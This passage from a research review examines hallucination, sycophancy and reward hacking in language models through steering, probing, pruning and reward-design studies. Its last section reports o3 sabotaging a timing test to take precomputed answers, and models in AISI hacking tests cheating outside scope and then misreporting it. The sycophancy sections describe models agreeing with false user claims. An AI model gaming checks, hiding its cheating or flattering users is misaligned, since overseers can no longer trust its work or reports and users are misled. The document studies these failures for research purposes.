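
To get more refusals, the researchers rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction:

*d* = cos 15° · *d*₁ + sin 15° · *d*₂ ≈ 0.97*d*₁ + 0.26*d*₂

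Here *d*₁ is the detection direction and *d*₂ is the part of the refusal direction orthogonal to it. They added this direction at strength 15 while Gemma answered a new set of questions.

| Type of question | Measure | Unmodified | With the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names (30) | Refused | 40% | 73% |
| Plausible inventions, such as the "Treaty of Valmora" (30) | Refused | 13% | 60% |
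| Well-known facts (25) | Correct | 100% | 100% |
| Obscure facts (20) | Correct | 100% | 95% |
| Real names that sound invented (10) | Correct | 60% | 60% |

The push caused one false refusal among the 55 real questions, or 1.8%. With so few questions, the true rate could be close to 10%. At strength 10, the push caused no false refusals, but Gemma refused only 57% of the obvious inventions and 33% of the plausible ones.

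The rotation itself may have contributed little. In an earlier trial with 20 invented names, the unrotated direction at the same strength produced 85% refusals and the rotated one 90%, a difference of one question. The researchers didn't compare the two on the new questions.

The same push changed many replies about made-up things and hardly any about real ones, so Gemma's state must have differed between the two cases. The state may have encoded which things were made up. Or the correct answers to familiar questions may have scored so far above the alternatives that the push couldn't change them.

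Detection and refusal are not always separate in Gemma either. Galeone and colleagues strengthened a feature for unrecognized names at layer 22 by a factor of up to 50 without changing how often the model refused. Ferrando and colleagues made the same model refuse almost every time by strengthening a similar feature in its middle layers. The choice of feature or the location of the edit could explain the difference.

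### Why the angle does not predict steering

Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detection direction and a control direction doesn't predict whether steering will work. They compared refusal with a behaviour that is easy to steer, Gemma's habit of wrapping data in formatting marks. A single direction both detected this habit and, when added to the activations, eliminated it. But a separate detector they built from the activations was almost orthogonal to the steering direction, just as it was for refusal, so a low cosine doesn't show that a behaviour is hard to steer.

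There is also no single detection direction to measure. Two of their directions each separated real from invented names almost perfectly, yet the cosine between them was only 0.11. This can happen when a state holds the same value twice along orthogonal directions, as in Jiang's example, because either copy reveals the value.

Models with similar angles also behaved very differently. Gemma 2 2B made up answers about 70% of the time, while Llama 3.2 1B, with a cosine of 0.20, refused every question about an invented thing. Gemma 2 9B had a cosine of 0.13 but resisted the push that worked on Gemma 2 2B.

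Galeone and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the direction that controls a behaviour also detects it. The formatting direction had an AUROC of about 1, and the refusal direction about 0.7. But researchers can only run this check once they have a direction that works, so they can't use it to predict whether steering will succeed.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame much of the problem on grading. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and declining earns 0. Even guessing a stranger's birthday, with a 1/365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and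 one gave partial credit.

They propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, stating it in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for guessing is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3. (The paper says 2 for the latter, which would correspond to a threshold of two-thirds.)

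| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 |
| 30% | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

"I don't know" scores 0 in every column. If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing has a higher expected score, even with only a 10% chance of being right. The fault is in the objective, because a model could represent its uncertainty perfectly and training on such scores would still teach it to ignore that information, producing a readout failure.

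OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model scores slightly higher on accuracy alone, but if each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4. The models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of declining more often.

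A test score doesn't change a model's parameters by itself, as OpenAI acknowledges, so the argument holds only if developers also train on similar scores or choose the models that do best on them. *KARL* (2026) provides some evidence about training. A model rewarded only for correct answers almost immediately stopped saying "I don't know", even as its accuracy rose.

Kalai and colleagues make a separate argument about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts that appear once indicate how many never appear at all, much as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect that others remain unseen. The exact bound is

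error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question, and *N* is the number of training examples. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training data. For birthdays, *m* is 364. If *s* is 20% and *δ* is 0, the bound is about 8% for a million examples and 19% for a billion.

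This argument is about missing information, and changing the grading won't supply a birthday that wasn't in the model's training data. The model may still be able to detect that it lacks the answer, and the grading affects whether its output reflects this. Kalai and colleagues point out that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can always decline to answer.

### Changing the reward

Many reinforcement learning methods sample several answers to a question and reinforce those that score above the group's average. If only correct answers earn a reward, an invented answer and "I don't know" score the same. *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer (the penalty of 1 in the table), so "I don't know" scores higher than an invented answer. *KARL* found that a fixed reward of this kind still didn't teach the model well enough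 when to decline.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trains a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. Declining every question would maximise this reward, so a penalty for drifting too far from the original model counteracts this. The share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 49.4% to 60.9% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and from 22.3% to 40.2% on PopQA, a set of factual questions, where most attempted answers were still wrong. The share of all questions answered correctly fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

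A model that declines too often can also stop learning. If every answer in a group is "I don't know", they all earn the same reward and the model has no better answer to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a theoretical account of this "abstention trap", which several other projects had encountered.

Another option is to have the model state its confidence with each answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines a reward for correctness with a Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The expected reward is

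*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

This is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The model therefore does best by giving its most likely answer and reporting its confidence honestly. The paper found that this improved accuracy and the match between confidence and accuracy. The method doesn't lose any good answers, but somebody still has to decide which low-confidence answers to ignore.

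### Examples of declining, and steering

Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples of declining. According to Ferrando and colleagues, the developers of Gemma 2 reported that such examples made the model more factual, and Meta also trained Llama 3.1 to decline questions when it lacks the knowledge to answer them. This training may explain Llama's odd results on SelfAware. Wagner found that it answered only 42% of a sample of the answerable questions correctly, so declining many of them was reasonable. Training on obscure facts may have taught it to decline trivia it would get wrong, but not questions that nobody can answer. The examples also have to match the model's knowledge, because an example of declining a question it could have answered teaches it to withhold a correct answer.

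Steering needs no further training, but it usually adjusts the model the same way for every question. An alternative is to intervene only when a probe detects a problem. When Wagner prompted a model to check every question's assumptions, the model objected to sound assumptions as well as false ones, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. Using the prompt only when a probe detected a false assumption tripled the share of the model's objections that were justified.

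A better probe lets a model decline unanswerable questions while losing fewer correct answers. On SelfAware, Wagner limited how often Llama 3.1 8B could answer unanswerable questions and how often it could give wrong answers. Under these limits, separate thresholds for answerability and confidence preserved 75% of its correct answers, compared with 31% for a single confidence threshold. On CREPE, where the wording provides fewer clues, models with 7 to 8 billion parameters could answer only 23–25% of the sound questions when limited to answering at most 15% of those with false assumptions.

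Newer comparisons still tend to overlook this drawback. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested 14 models on 3,000 questions about invented things, events after their training data ended, very obscure facts and details missing from a supplied document. The models' overall honesty scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, although nearly all could extract information that was in a document. But two of the three measures behind these scores reward declining to answer or avoiding errors stated without qualification, so a model that declined all 3,000 questions would get full marks on both.

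## Sycophancy: overriding a known truth or updating on the user's claim

A model that can answer a question correctly may still give a different answer when a user suggests one. For example, it may name Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked neutrally, but agree with a user who says the capital is Sydney and asks for confirmation. One explanation is that the model internally represents the user's claim as false but agrees anyway, which would be a readout failure. The other is that it treats the claim as evidence and gives it too much weight, so its internal state may favour Sydney by the time it answers. The right fix depends on which explanation is correct, because a model that learns to resist every claim will also resist good corrections.

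### Attention heads that respond to false claims

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, defends the first account with experiments on twelve open models from five companies. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, each of which adds a vector to the state. Pandey looked for heads that respond to false claims in two kinds of prompt. In one, a user states a belief about the answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the other, nobody states a belief, and the model has to say whether a statement is true or false. For each kind of prompt, Pandey scored every head by

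importance = ‖*ō*(wrong) − *ō*(right)‖

where *ō* is the head's average output on prompts containing a wrong or a right answer, and the bars denote the length of the difference.

Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads. The 15 most important for one kind of prompt and the 15 most important for the other had 13 in common, while chance would give about one (15²/208). Across the twelve models, the two lists shared 40–87% of their heads. The two kinds of prompt used different trivia questions, so shared names can't explain the overlap. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with one that required no judgement of correctness, the overlap in Gemma fell to 5 of 15.

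Pandey labels the true-or-false task "factual lying", although the model is judging statements in it, not asserting falsehoods. A third task told models to lie. In the seven models tested, 25–74% of the most important heads for sycophancy were also among the most important for this third task. Pandey also changed the signals on individual connections between heads in Gemma and Microsoft's Phi-4, and the effects on the output were nearly proportional across the three tasks, with correlations of at least 0.97. The tasks therefore share components, as expected if each involves comparing a claim with what the model has stored.

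### Does the model know that the user is wrong?

Setting the output of Gemma's 13 shared heads to zero raised the model's agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference, not knowledge.

Gemma's true-or-false score of 69% leaves a gap in this argument. If Gemma can answer a share *k* of the questions and guesses on the rest, then *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.69, so *k* is only 38%. Pandey doesn't describe limiting the test to questions the model can answer, and Gemma originally accepted 28% of false claims. All of those claims could have concerned the 62% of questions it couldn't answer, where there was no known truth to override.

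The same arithmetic gives a firmer result for the modified model, which could judge about 40% of the statements correctly in isolation but rejected only 19% of false claims. It must therefore have accepted at least 21% of the false claims despite being able to judge them correctly. Silencing the heads thus created readout failures, but that doesn't show that Gemma's original errors were readout failures.

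A general tendency to say "yes" could also explain the jump to 81%. When Pandey passed the heads' shared direction through Gemma's output matrix, one end favoured words such as "none" and "neither", and the other favoured "yup", "agreed" and "yes". Silencing the heads may therefore have made the model less likely to say "no", whatever the user had claimed. Checking this would require knowing how often the modified model agreed with correct claims, but Pandey reports only its agreement with false ones.

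In Qwen3-8B, silencing the shared heads had the opposite effect, lowering the rate of agreement with false claims by 61 percentage points from 100%. The model's true-or-false accuracy was 50% before and after, no better than guessing, so the unchanged score can't show that the edit preserved the model's knowledge.

The best evidence for an override would be a signal of error on the same prompts where the model goes on to agree. Pandey used the logit lens at every layer to compare prompts that ended in agreement with those that ended in disagreement. In Gemma and Mistral-7B, the gap between the two groups peaked before the last layer and then shrank, which Pandey interprets as the model detecting the error and then overriding it. But either group can cause a peak in the gap between their averages, so the peak doesn't prove that the model ever leaned towards the right answer on the prompts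 where it agreed. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap was largest at the final layer, with no sign of a late override.

In the method section, Pandey defines the signal as a linear difference between true and false assertions and makes no claim about conscious knowledge or intent. Even in that limited sense, "knows they're wrong" overstates the results. The experiments show that models carry information about whether users' claims are correct, and that in several models this information helps them disagree, but not that the information was present each time a model gave in.

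### What remained after training reduced sycophancy

Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B started from the same pretrained parameters but were trained differently afterward. The older model agreed with 39% of false claims and the newer one with 3.5%. The overlap between the two lists of heads changed little, from 57 of 72 in the older model to 51 of 72 in the newer one. Deleting the sycophancy direction, which separates prompts with wrong claims from prompts with right ones, raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and 27 in the newer one.

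Pandey says that the newer training masked the underlying circuit without removing it. The numbers also fit a more favourable interpretation, that training taught the model to make better use of its error signal. If a model relies more on this signal to disagree, deleting the signal will reduce its disagreement more. Even after the deletion, the newer model agreed with fewer false claims than the older one, about 30% compared with about 50%.

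Pandey then trained two smaller models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. On a separate set of questions, agreement with false claims fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma 2 2B. A probe trained on users' claims still distinguished true statements from false ones almost as well as before. Its AUROC fell from 0.844 to 0.836 in Mistral and from 0.674 to 0.648 in Gemma. Training on the same prompts with shuffled preferences left both figures nearly unchanged.

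The shared heads alone are a poor indicator of how sycophantic a model is. They also persisted when another DPO project turned Mistral-7B into the model Zephyr, although sycophancy rose 3.6-fold.

### The same false claim from other sources

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose that sycophantic models update on the user's claim. They gave multiple-choice questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and kept only the questions that each model answered correctly, which avoids the gap in Pandey's experiment. They then added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong option and varied only its source. The prompt attributed the wrong answer to the user ("I believe the answer is..."), a friend, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool.

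Claims from all these sources led models to give up correct answers, and credible sources moved them far more than the user did. When the user backed one wrong option and a professor or similar authority backed another, models that changed their answer usually sided with the authority. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%. Still, an unsupported claim from the user moved models more than one from a friend or stranger.

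Bayes' rule shows why following a false claim can be reasonable. The odds in favour of the model's own answer after hearing a claim are

odds after = odds before × *P*(claim | own answer right) / *P*(claim | own answer wrong)

Suppose there are two options and the model is 80% sure of its answer, or odds of 4 to 1. If a source that is right 90% of the time names the other option, the odds become 4 × 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.44, so the model should switch to that option with about 69% confidence. If a user who is right 60% of the time names it instead, the odds are 4 × 0.4/0.6 ≈ 2.7, and the model should keep its answer. Shapira and colleagues judge whether an update is warranted by the support available at the time, regardless of whether the claim turns out to be true. They use Bayes' rule as a standard of comparison and don't suggest that models follow it. In their account, a model is factually sycophantic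 when it updates by giving a bare assertion more weight than it deserves.

### Whether the user is watching

Models might treat the user's claim as evidence and also try to please the user. To separate these influences, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond (the user-visible condition) or that only an independent grader would see it (the private-grader condition). In both conditions, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief moved answers by similar amounts in the two conditions.

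The models could have ignored the instructions, so the researchers added a second task. Choosing RELAY earned points only if the user received the response, while choosing SAFE earned a fixed number regardless. This task and direct questions about who would see the answer checked whether the models understood the conditions and could act on them.

The result counts against the idea that models work out what will please the user and adjust their answers when the user is watching. It doesn't rule out a habit of agreeing. If training rewarded agreement in thousands of conversations, the model could keep agreeing without considering its audience. Removing the audience, as the private-grader condition does, would not remove that habit.

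A user's wish, such as "I really want the answer to be B", is no evidence that B is right. Yet in the same paper's tests of two smaller models, such wishes overturned 58% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 74% of Qwen2.5-7B's. Stated beliefs and doubts overturned 57% and 51%. Giving too much weight to evidence therefore can't be the whole explanation in these models. They may have treated the wish as an instruction, or been more likely to choose any option that the prompt named.

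### Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and a thousand weights

Claude Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5, adopting the user's suggestion 21% of the time compared with Sonnet's 78%. But Opus also adopted suggestions from sources described as reliable only 27% of the time, compared with Sonnet's 98%, and it resisted them even when its own answer was wrong and the source was right. Opus treated the user and the reliable source almost alike, with adoption rates 6 points apart, while Sonnet's were 20 points apart. A test containing only false claims from users would rank Opus well ahead and wouldn't detect its resistance to reliable sources.

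Opus might have been more confident in its answers. In the two-option example, a model that is 95% confident shouldn't change its answer even when a source that is right 90% of the time disagrees. To control for such differences, Shapira and colleagues altered one model at a time with anti-sycophancy instructions or steering. The instructions mentioned only the user, yet the models adopted fewer suggestions from reliable sources as well as from the user. The two drops correlated at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in the open ones.

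They then looked for parameters that support sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 cases in which each model had given in to a user, and scored each weight *w* by the average of

−*w* · ∂*ℓ*/∂*w*

where *ℓ* is the loss on the sycophantic reply. This estimates how much the loss would rise if *w* were zero. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.2 scores 0.1, so removing it should make the sycophantic reply slightly less likely. The researchers protected weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million.

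After this pruning, users overturned Llama's correct answers 38% of the time, down from 57%, and Qwen's 29% of the time, down from 51%. Removing random weights of similar size and location had almost no effect. The models kept most of their general abilities, including learning invented labels from examples in the prompt. But they also became less responsive to reliable sources, even though the weights were chosen without using such sources. The table shows how far a claim moved the log-odds towards the answer it named, before and after pruning.

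| Claim | Llama, from user | Llama, from reliable source | Qwen, from user | Qwen, from reliable source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the right answer after a wrong first answer | 5.9 → 3.0 | 6.1 → 2.9 | 19.1 → 13.3 | 24.9 → 18.7 |
| Names a wrong answer after a right first answer | 5.6 → 3.6 | 6.5 → 3.9 | 16.4 → 9.4 | 25.0 → 15.9 |

In Llama, useful corrections from reliable sources lost 53% of their influence, while harmful suggestions from users lost 35%. Qwen did better, with useful corrections losing 25% and harmful suggestions losing 42%.

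Some of the shared machinery may only copy an answer named in the prompt. When a user doubted the correct answer without naming another, pruning reduced the effect of that doubt by only 11% in Llama. Copying can't explain the 39% reduction in Qwen.

When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, 39% of the chosen weights in Llama and 30% in Qwen matched the sycophancy set. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with new examples, 85% and 70% matched, and when they selected weights for factual recall, about 1% did. So updating on reliable sources and deferring to users share some weights, but many could still be specific to one or the other.

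### When the internal marking of truth changes

Both accounts take for granted that researchers can tell what a model represents as true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, show that this can depend on what came earlier in the conversation. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell correct yes-or-no answers from incorrect ones. They then measured

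margin = Σ [*φ*(*q*, *a*⁺) − *φ*(*q*, *a*⁻)]

where *φ* is the probe's score, *q* is a question, *a*⁺ is its correct answer and *a*⁻ its incorrect one. If a correct answer scores 2 and the incorrect one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores swap, it adds −3.

An early version of the probe failed when a user declared an "opposite day" and the prompt gave a few reversed answers. The researchers therefore included such prompts in the probe's training, so that it would track correctness and not just the answer the situation called for. They then fed Gemma a prewritten conversation in which the model affirms the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive for basic science questions but became negative for questions about chakras. Gemma's accuracy on chakra questions likewise fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions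 was still 95%.

Lampinen and colleagues think role play explains their results better than a lasting change in what the model believes. When they had Gemma process an argument between two AI systems about whether they were conscious, the representation flipped as the speaker changed. Clearly fictional stories had much weaker effects. The conversations were extreme, and none included a user who simply insisted on a wrong answer. The probe also read the model's state after an answer had appeared in the text, so the study doesn't establish that the flipped representation caused the wrong answers.

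This adds a third possibility for sycophancy, between the model overriding a firm belief and the user changing that belief. The model may represent what is true according to the character it is playing, and an agreeable character may hold that the user is right. A probe trained outside the conversation would then indicate that the model "believes" the false claim, even though the right answer is still in the model's parameters and would return in a new conversation. A different probe might also find the right answer in the model's current state, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* did with a probe trained on both kinds of context.

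### Where both accounts can hold

If a model represents the user's claim as false but agrees with it anyway, the right answer should still be decodable on those prompts, and strengthening that signal should make the model give the right answer. If the user's claim has changed the model's assessment, late layers should favour the false answer, and the same claim from other sources should have a similar effect. If the model overrides the right answer to gain the user's approval, it should do so less often when only a private grader will see its response.

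The two main experiments are nevertheless compatible, because a model's answer can depend on the claim and the error signal at once. Suppose the score for agreeing is

*a* · *c* − *b* · *e*

where *c* is the apparent support for the claim, *e* is the strength of the signal that the claim is wrong, and *a* and *b* are the weights the model gives them. Let *a* = 3, *b* = 2 and *e* = 1, with *c* = 1 for a bare claim from a user and *c* = 3 for a textbook. The user's claim scores 1 and the textbook's scores 7, so the model accepts both. Silencing the error signal sets *b* to 0 and raises the user's score to 3, as in Pandey's experiment on Gemma. Pruning that lowers *a* to 0.5 brings the scores to −1.5 and −0.5, so the model rejects the user and the textbook alike, an extreme form of what Shapira and colleagues observed. Lowering *c* to 0.5 for bare claims alone would give −0.5 for the user and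 leave the textbook at 7.

In this example, the model represents the user's error and also updates on the claim. Its mistake is a readout failure, because a stronger weight on the error signal would have produced the right answer. If the claim had reduced *e* to 0 in an earlier layer, later layers would have no error signal to use. To distinguish these cases, researchers could take questions that a model answers correctly when the user makes no claim, keep the prompts on which it gives in to a false claim, and test whether a probe can still decode the original answer. The probe's training data would need to include conversations with true and false claims, so that its direction has the same meaning in both.

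### Agreement, opinion and praise

Neither account explains all forms of sycophancy equally well. Praise such as "You are brilliant" needn't depend on any claim by the user, so there may be nothing to update on and no known truth to override. When a model agrees with a user's politics, there is no single correct answer for it to hide.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2025) compared praise, agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones, using arithmetic and simple facts that the models knew. In early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99, but by layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly orthogonal to both throughout. Adding one direction to the model's activations mostly changed the matching behaviour and had little effect on the other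 two.

This is some of the better evidence that sycophancy involves overriding a known truth, because the model's state differed when it agreed with something it could recognize as false. However, the unmodified model almost never accepted false claims on these questions, so the main experiment induced sycophancy rather than reducing it. The difference in state may be less clear on questions where the model is unsure.

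In some models, factual and opinion sycophancy also have different internal representations. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied models that either held their position or gave in after a user pushed back. In Gemma 3 12B, a probe trained on factual cases scored an AUROC of 0.91 on opinions, close to the 0.93 of a probe trained on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the corresponding scores were 0.61 and 0.92. The steering directions for the two kinds of sycophancy had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Pandey found that many of the same attention heads responded to both factual claims and opinions, but wrote in nearly orthogonal directions for the two.

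Shapira and colleagues' pruning had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or on validation of users' personal choices. The average rate of positive feedback went from 49% to 50% in Llama and from 42% to 48% in Qwen. Their account is therefore about factual sycophancy, and fixing that may not change flattery.

### Where in training sycophancy appears

Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, because people often prefer replies that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released versions from several stages of training. The table shows results averaged across the three models. Supervised fine-tuning means training on example replies.

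| Kind of sycophancy | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer after a rebuttal | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agreeing with a user's opinion (50% is neutral) | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Social, such as validating the user | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. Social sycophancy rose mainly during supervised fine-tuning. Factual sycophancy was highest in the pretrained models, before any training to win approval. This fits the updating account, because text prediction already rewards a model for using information in the prompt. However, the pretrained models often wrote malformed replies, so their scores are less reliable. SmolLM3's rate also fell much lower, to 24.5%, partway through training,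 and supervised fine-tuning then raised it to 53.4%.

The results don't entirely rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Much of the fine-tuning data came from other AI models that had gone through preference training, and could have passed on their tendencies. In all three families, the preferred replies also lay further along a sycophancy direction than the rejected ones.

Preference training can have a larger effect when sycophancy is tested differently. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that OLMo 3 became much more likely during DPO to change its answer when told "That's incorrect." Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only 3.3 points at this stage, using rebuttals that included arguments and citations. The preferred replies in OLMo's data came mostly from a large Qwen model,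 and the rejected ones from a small Qwen model that was far less sycophantic. An AI judge rated fewer than 1% of the replies as sycophantic, so OLMo may have learned to be sycophantic from subtle differences between the two models' writing.

### Repairs and responsiveness to evidence

Instructions, steering and pruning all reduce sycophancy in some settings, but their side effects differ. The table shows Shapira and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first three columns show how often the user overturned a correct answer, and the last shows accuracy on trivia questions without any user claim.

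| Change to the model | Belief or doubt | Wish | Argument | Trivia accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 58% | 90% | 62% |
| 1,000 weights removed | 38% | 39% | 55% | 62% |
| Told to check claims before agreeing | 22% | 4% | 79% | 37% |
| Told to put truth above approval | 43% | 19% | 90% | 54% |
| Steering | 55% | 41% | 85% | 22% |

Instructing Llama to check claims almost eliminated the influence of wishes but left most of the influence of arguments. Llama can evidently distinguish pressure from apparent reasons when instructed to. A repair would also need to keep it from yielding to empty arguments like the ones used here, such as saying that an option "follows from the key fact in the question". The instruction also lowered trivia accuracy by 25 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced yielding to beliefs and doubts by only 3 points.

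Steering did worst in this comparison, barely reducing sycophancy while cutting trivia accuracy by almost two-thirds. Its direction came from the difference between prompts with and without a user's wrong suggestion, so it may encode the presence of any suggestion, including a good one. Vennemeyer and colleagues' separate directions for true and false agreement offer a better starting point, since steering against false agreement could in principle leave true agreement intact. Baez and colleagues also got better results by separating factual from opinion sycophancy. With one combined direction, they could lower the two rates in Llama to 11% and 14%. With two directions and separate strengths, they reached 9% and 7%, although having two settings to adjust makes some improvement likely. Lampinen and colleagues found that the same push could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation,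 which is a problem for any fixed direction.

Preference training can teach a model to resist false claims without teaching it to reject every claim. Half of Pandey's training prompts contained a correct claim, and the preferred reply to those was to agree, so a model that always disagreed would do badly. But all the claims came from the user. A model could succeed by comparing each claim with its own memory, and the data wouldn't teach it to trust a textbook when its memory was wrong. Pandey doesn't report how often the trained models accepted correct claims.

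Rewarding correct final answers could teach a model to distinguish pressure from evidence, provided that the training data contain both. Suppose that when a source contradicts the model's first answer, the model is right with probability *p* and the source with probability *r*. Keeping the answer has an expected reward of *p* and switching has an expected reward of *r*, so the model should switch only if *r* is greater than *p*. If the training data contain only false claims from users, *r* is 0 and the best policy is never to switch. Suppose instead that the model is right in 60% of its conflicts with users and the users are right in 30%, while the model is right in 5% of its conflicts with textbooks and the textbooks are right in 90%. The same reward then favours resisting users and following textbooks. The data should also include users who give sound arguments, or the model may learn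 to judge claims by who makes them. Shapira and colleagues describe separating sycophancy from useful updating as an open goal, and expect it to require targeted training.

Fel and colleagues changed the training objective directly. During DPO, a model learns to score preferred replies above rejected ones. They added a penalty that grows with how much this difference in scores depends on a sycophancy direction:

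total loss = DPO loss + *λ* · 𝔼[*ν*²]

Here *ν* measures the dependence, 𝔼 is the average over training examples and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. In OLMo 3 7B, the penalty kept sycophancy near its level before DPO while preserving the gains on six general benchmarks. It also worked in models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering the data did little better than training more slowly. A retrained probe could still detect sycophancy perfectly, so the penalty reduced the model's reliance on the information without erasing it.

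The counting repairs connected unused information to the output, whereas this repair keeps the model from learning to rely on information that should not affect its output. Its effect on useful updating is unclear, because the sycophancy score is the share of answers that a model changes after the user challenges them without giving a reason. A model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score, so the penalized models also need a test in which the user is right and can show why.

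## Reward hacking: whether the model knows it is cheating

In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle through the same few targets and never finished the race. As METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) points out, the agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game represented or how people intended the game to work. Its reward hacking was a representation failure, because its internal state contained no information that its designers wanted it to race.

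METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, contrasts this agent with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In one test, METR asked o3 for a program that would do a calculation as fast as possible. o3 wrote one that interfered with the timing and took the answer the scoring system had already computed. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. It could recognize the plan as cheating but had produced it anyway, which suggests a readout failure.

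On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably answered that its hacks matched what the user wanted. METR suggests that models may treat some tests as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

If o3 cheated because it misunderstood the rules, clearer rules should have stopped the cheating. METR added various instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research with real-world consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. That result is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 88%, so METR could have missed a moderate effect of the wording. Still, a missing instruction is unlikely to explain most of the cheating on this task.

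The opportunity to cheat may have mattered more. o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on one broad set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could read the whole scoring program. METR acknowledges that the second set may also have been harder.

### Why an answer given afterwards is weak evidence

Newer models have been less likely than o3 to call their conduct wrong. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated computer system. Each test had a defined scope and rules, and AISI counted any step outside them as cheating. Another AI model searched the records for such steps and probably missed some. Every model tried to cheat in some runs. When AISI asked about it afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit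 what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

Some models said that their actions were allowed, and AISI thinks this may sometimes have been a misunderstanding. That is plausible because the task told the model to hack, and only the scope separated permitted attacks from forbidden ones. Misreading the scope would be a representation failure. In other runs, the model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took the action anyway. Those runs are better evidence of a readout failure than o3's ten answers, because the model expressed doubt before it acted.

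An answer given afterwards can reflect a judgement the model made only when asked. METR's question directed o3's attention to the user's intention, which may have played no part in producing the plan. The Volvo B58 probe had a similar limitation, because it tested recognition rather than recall.

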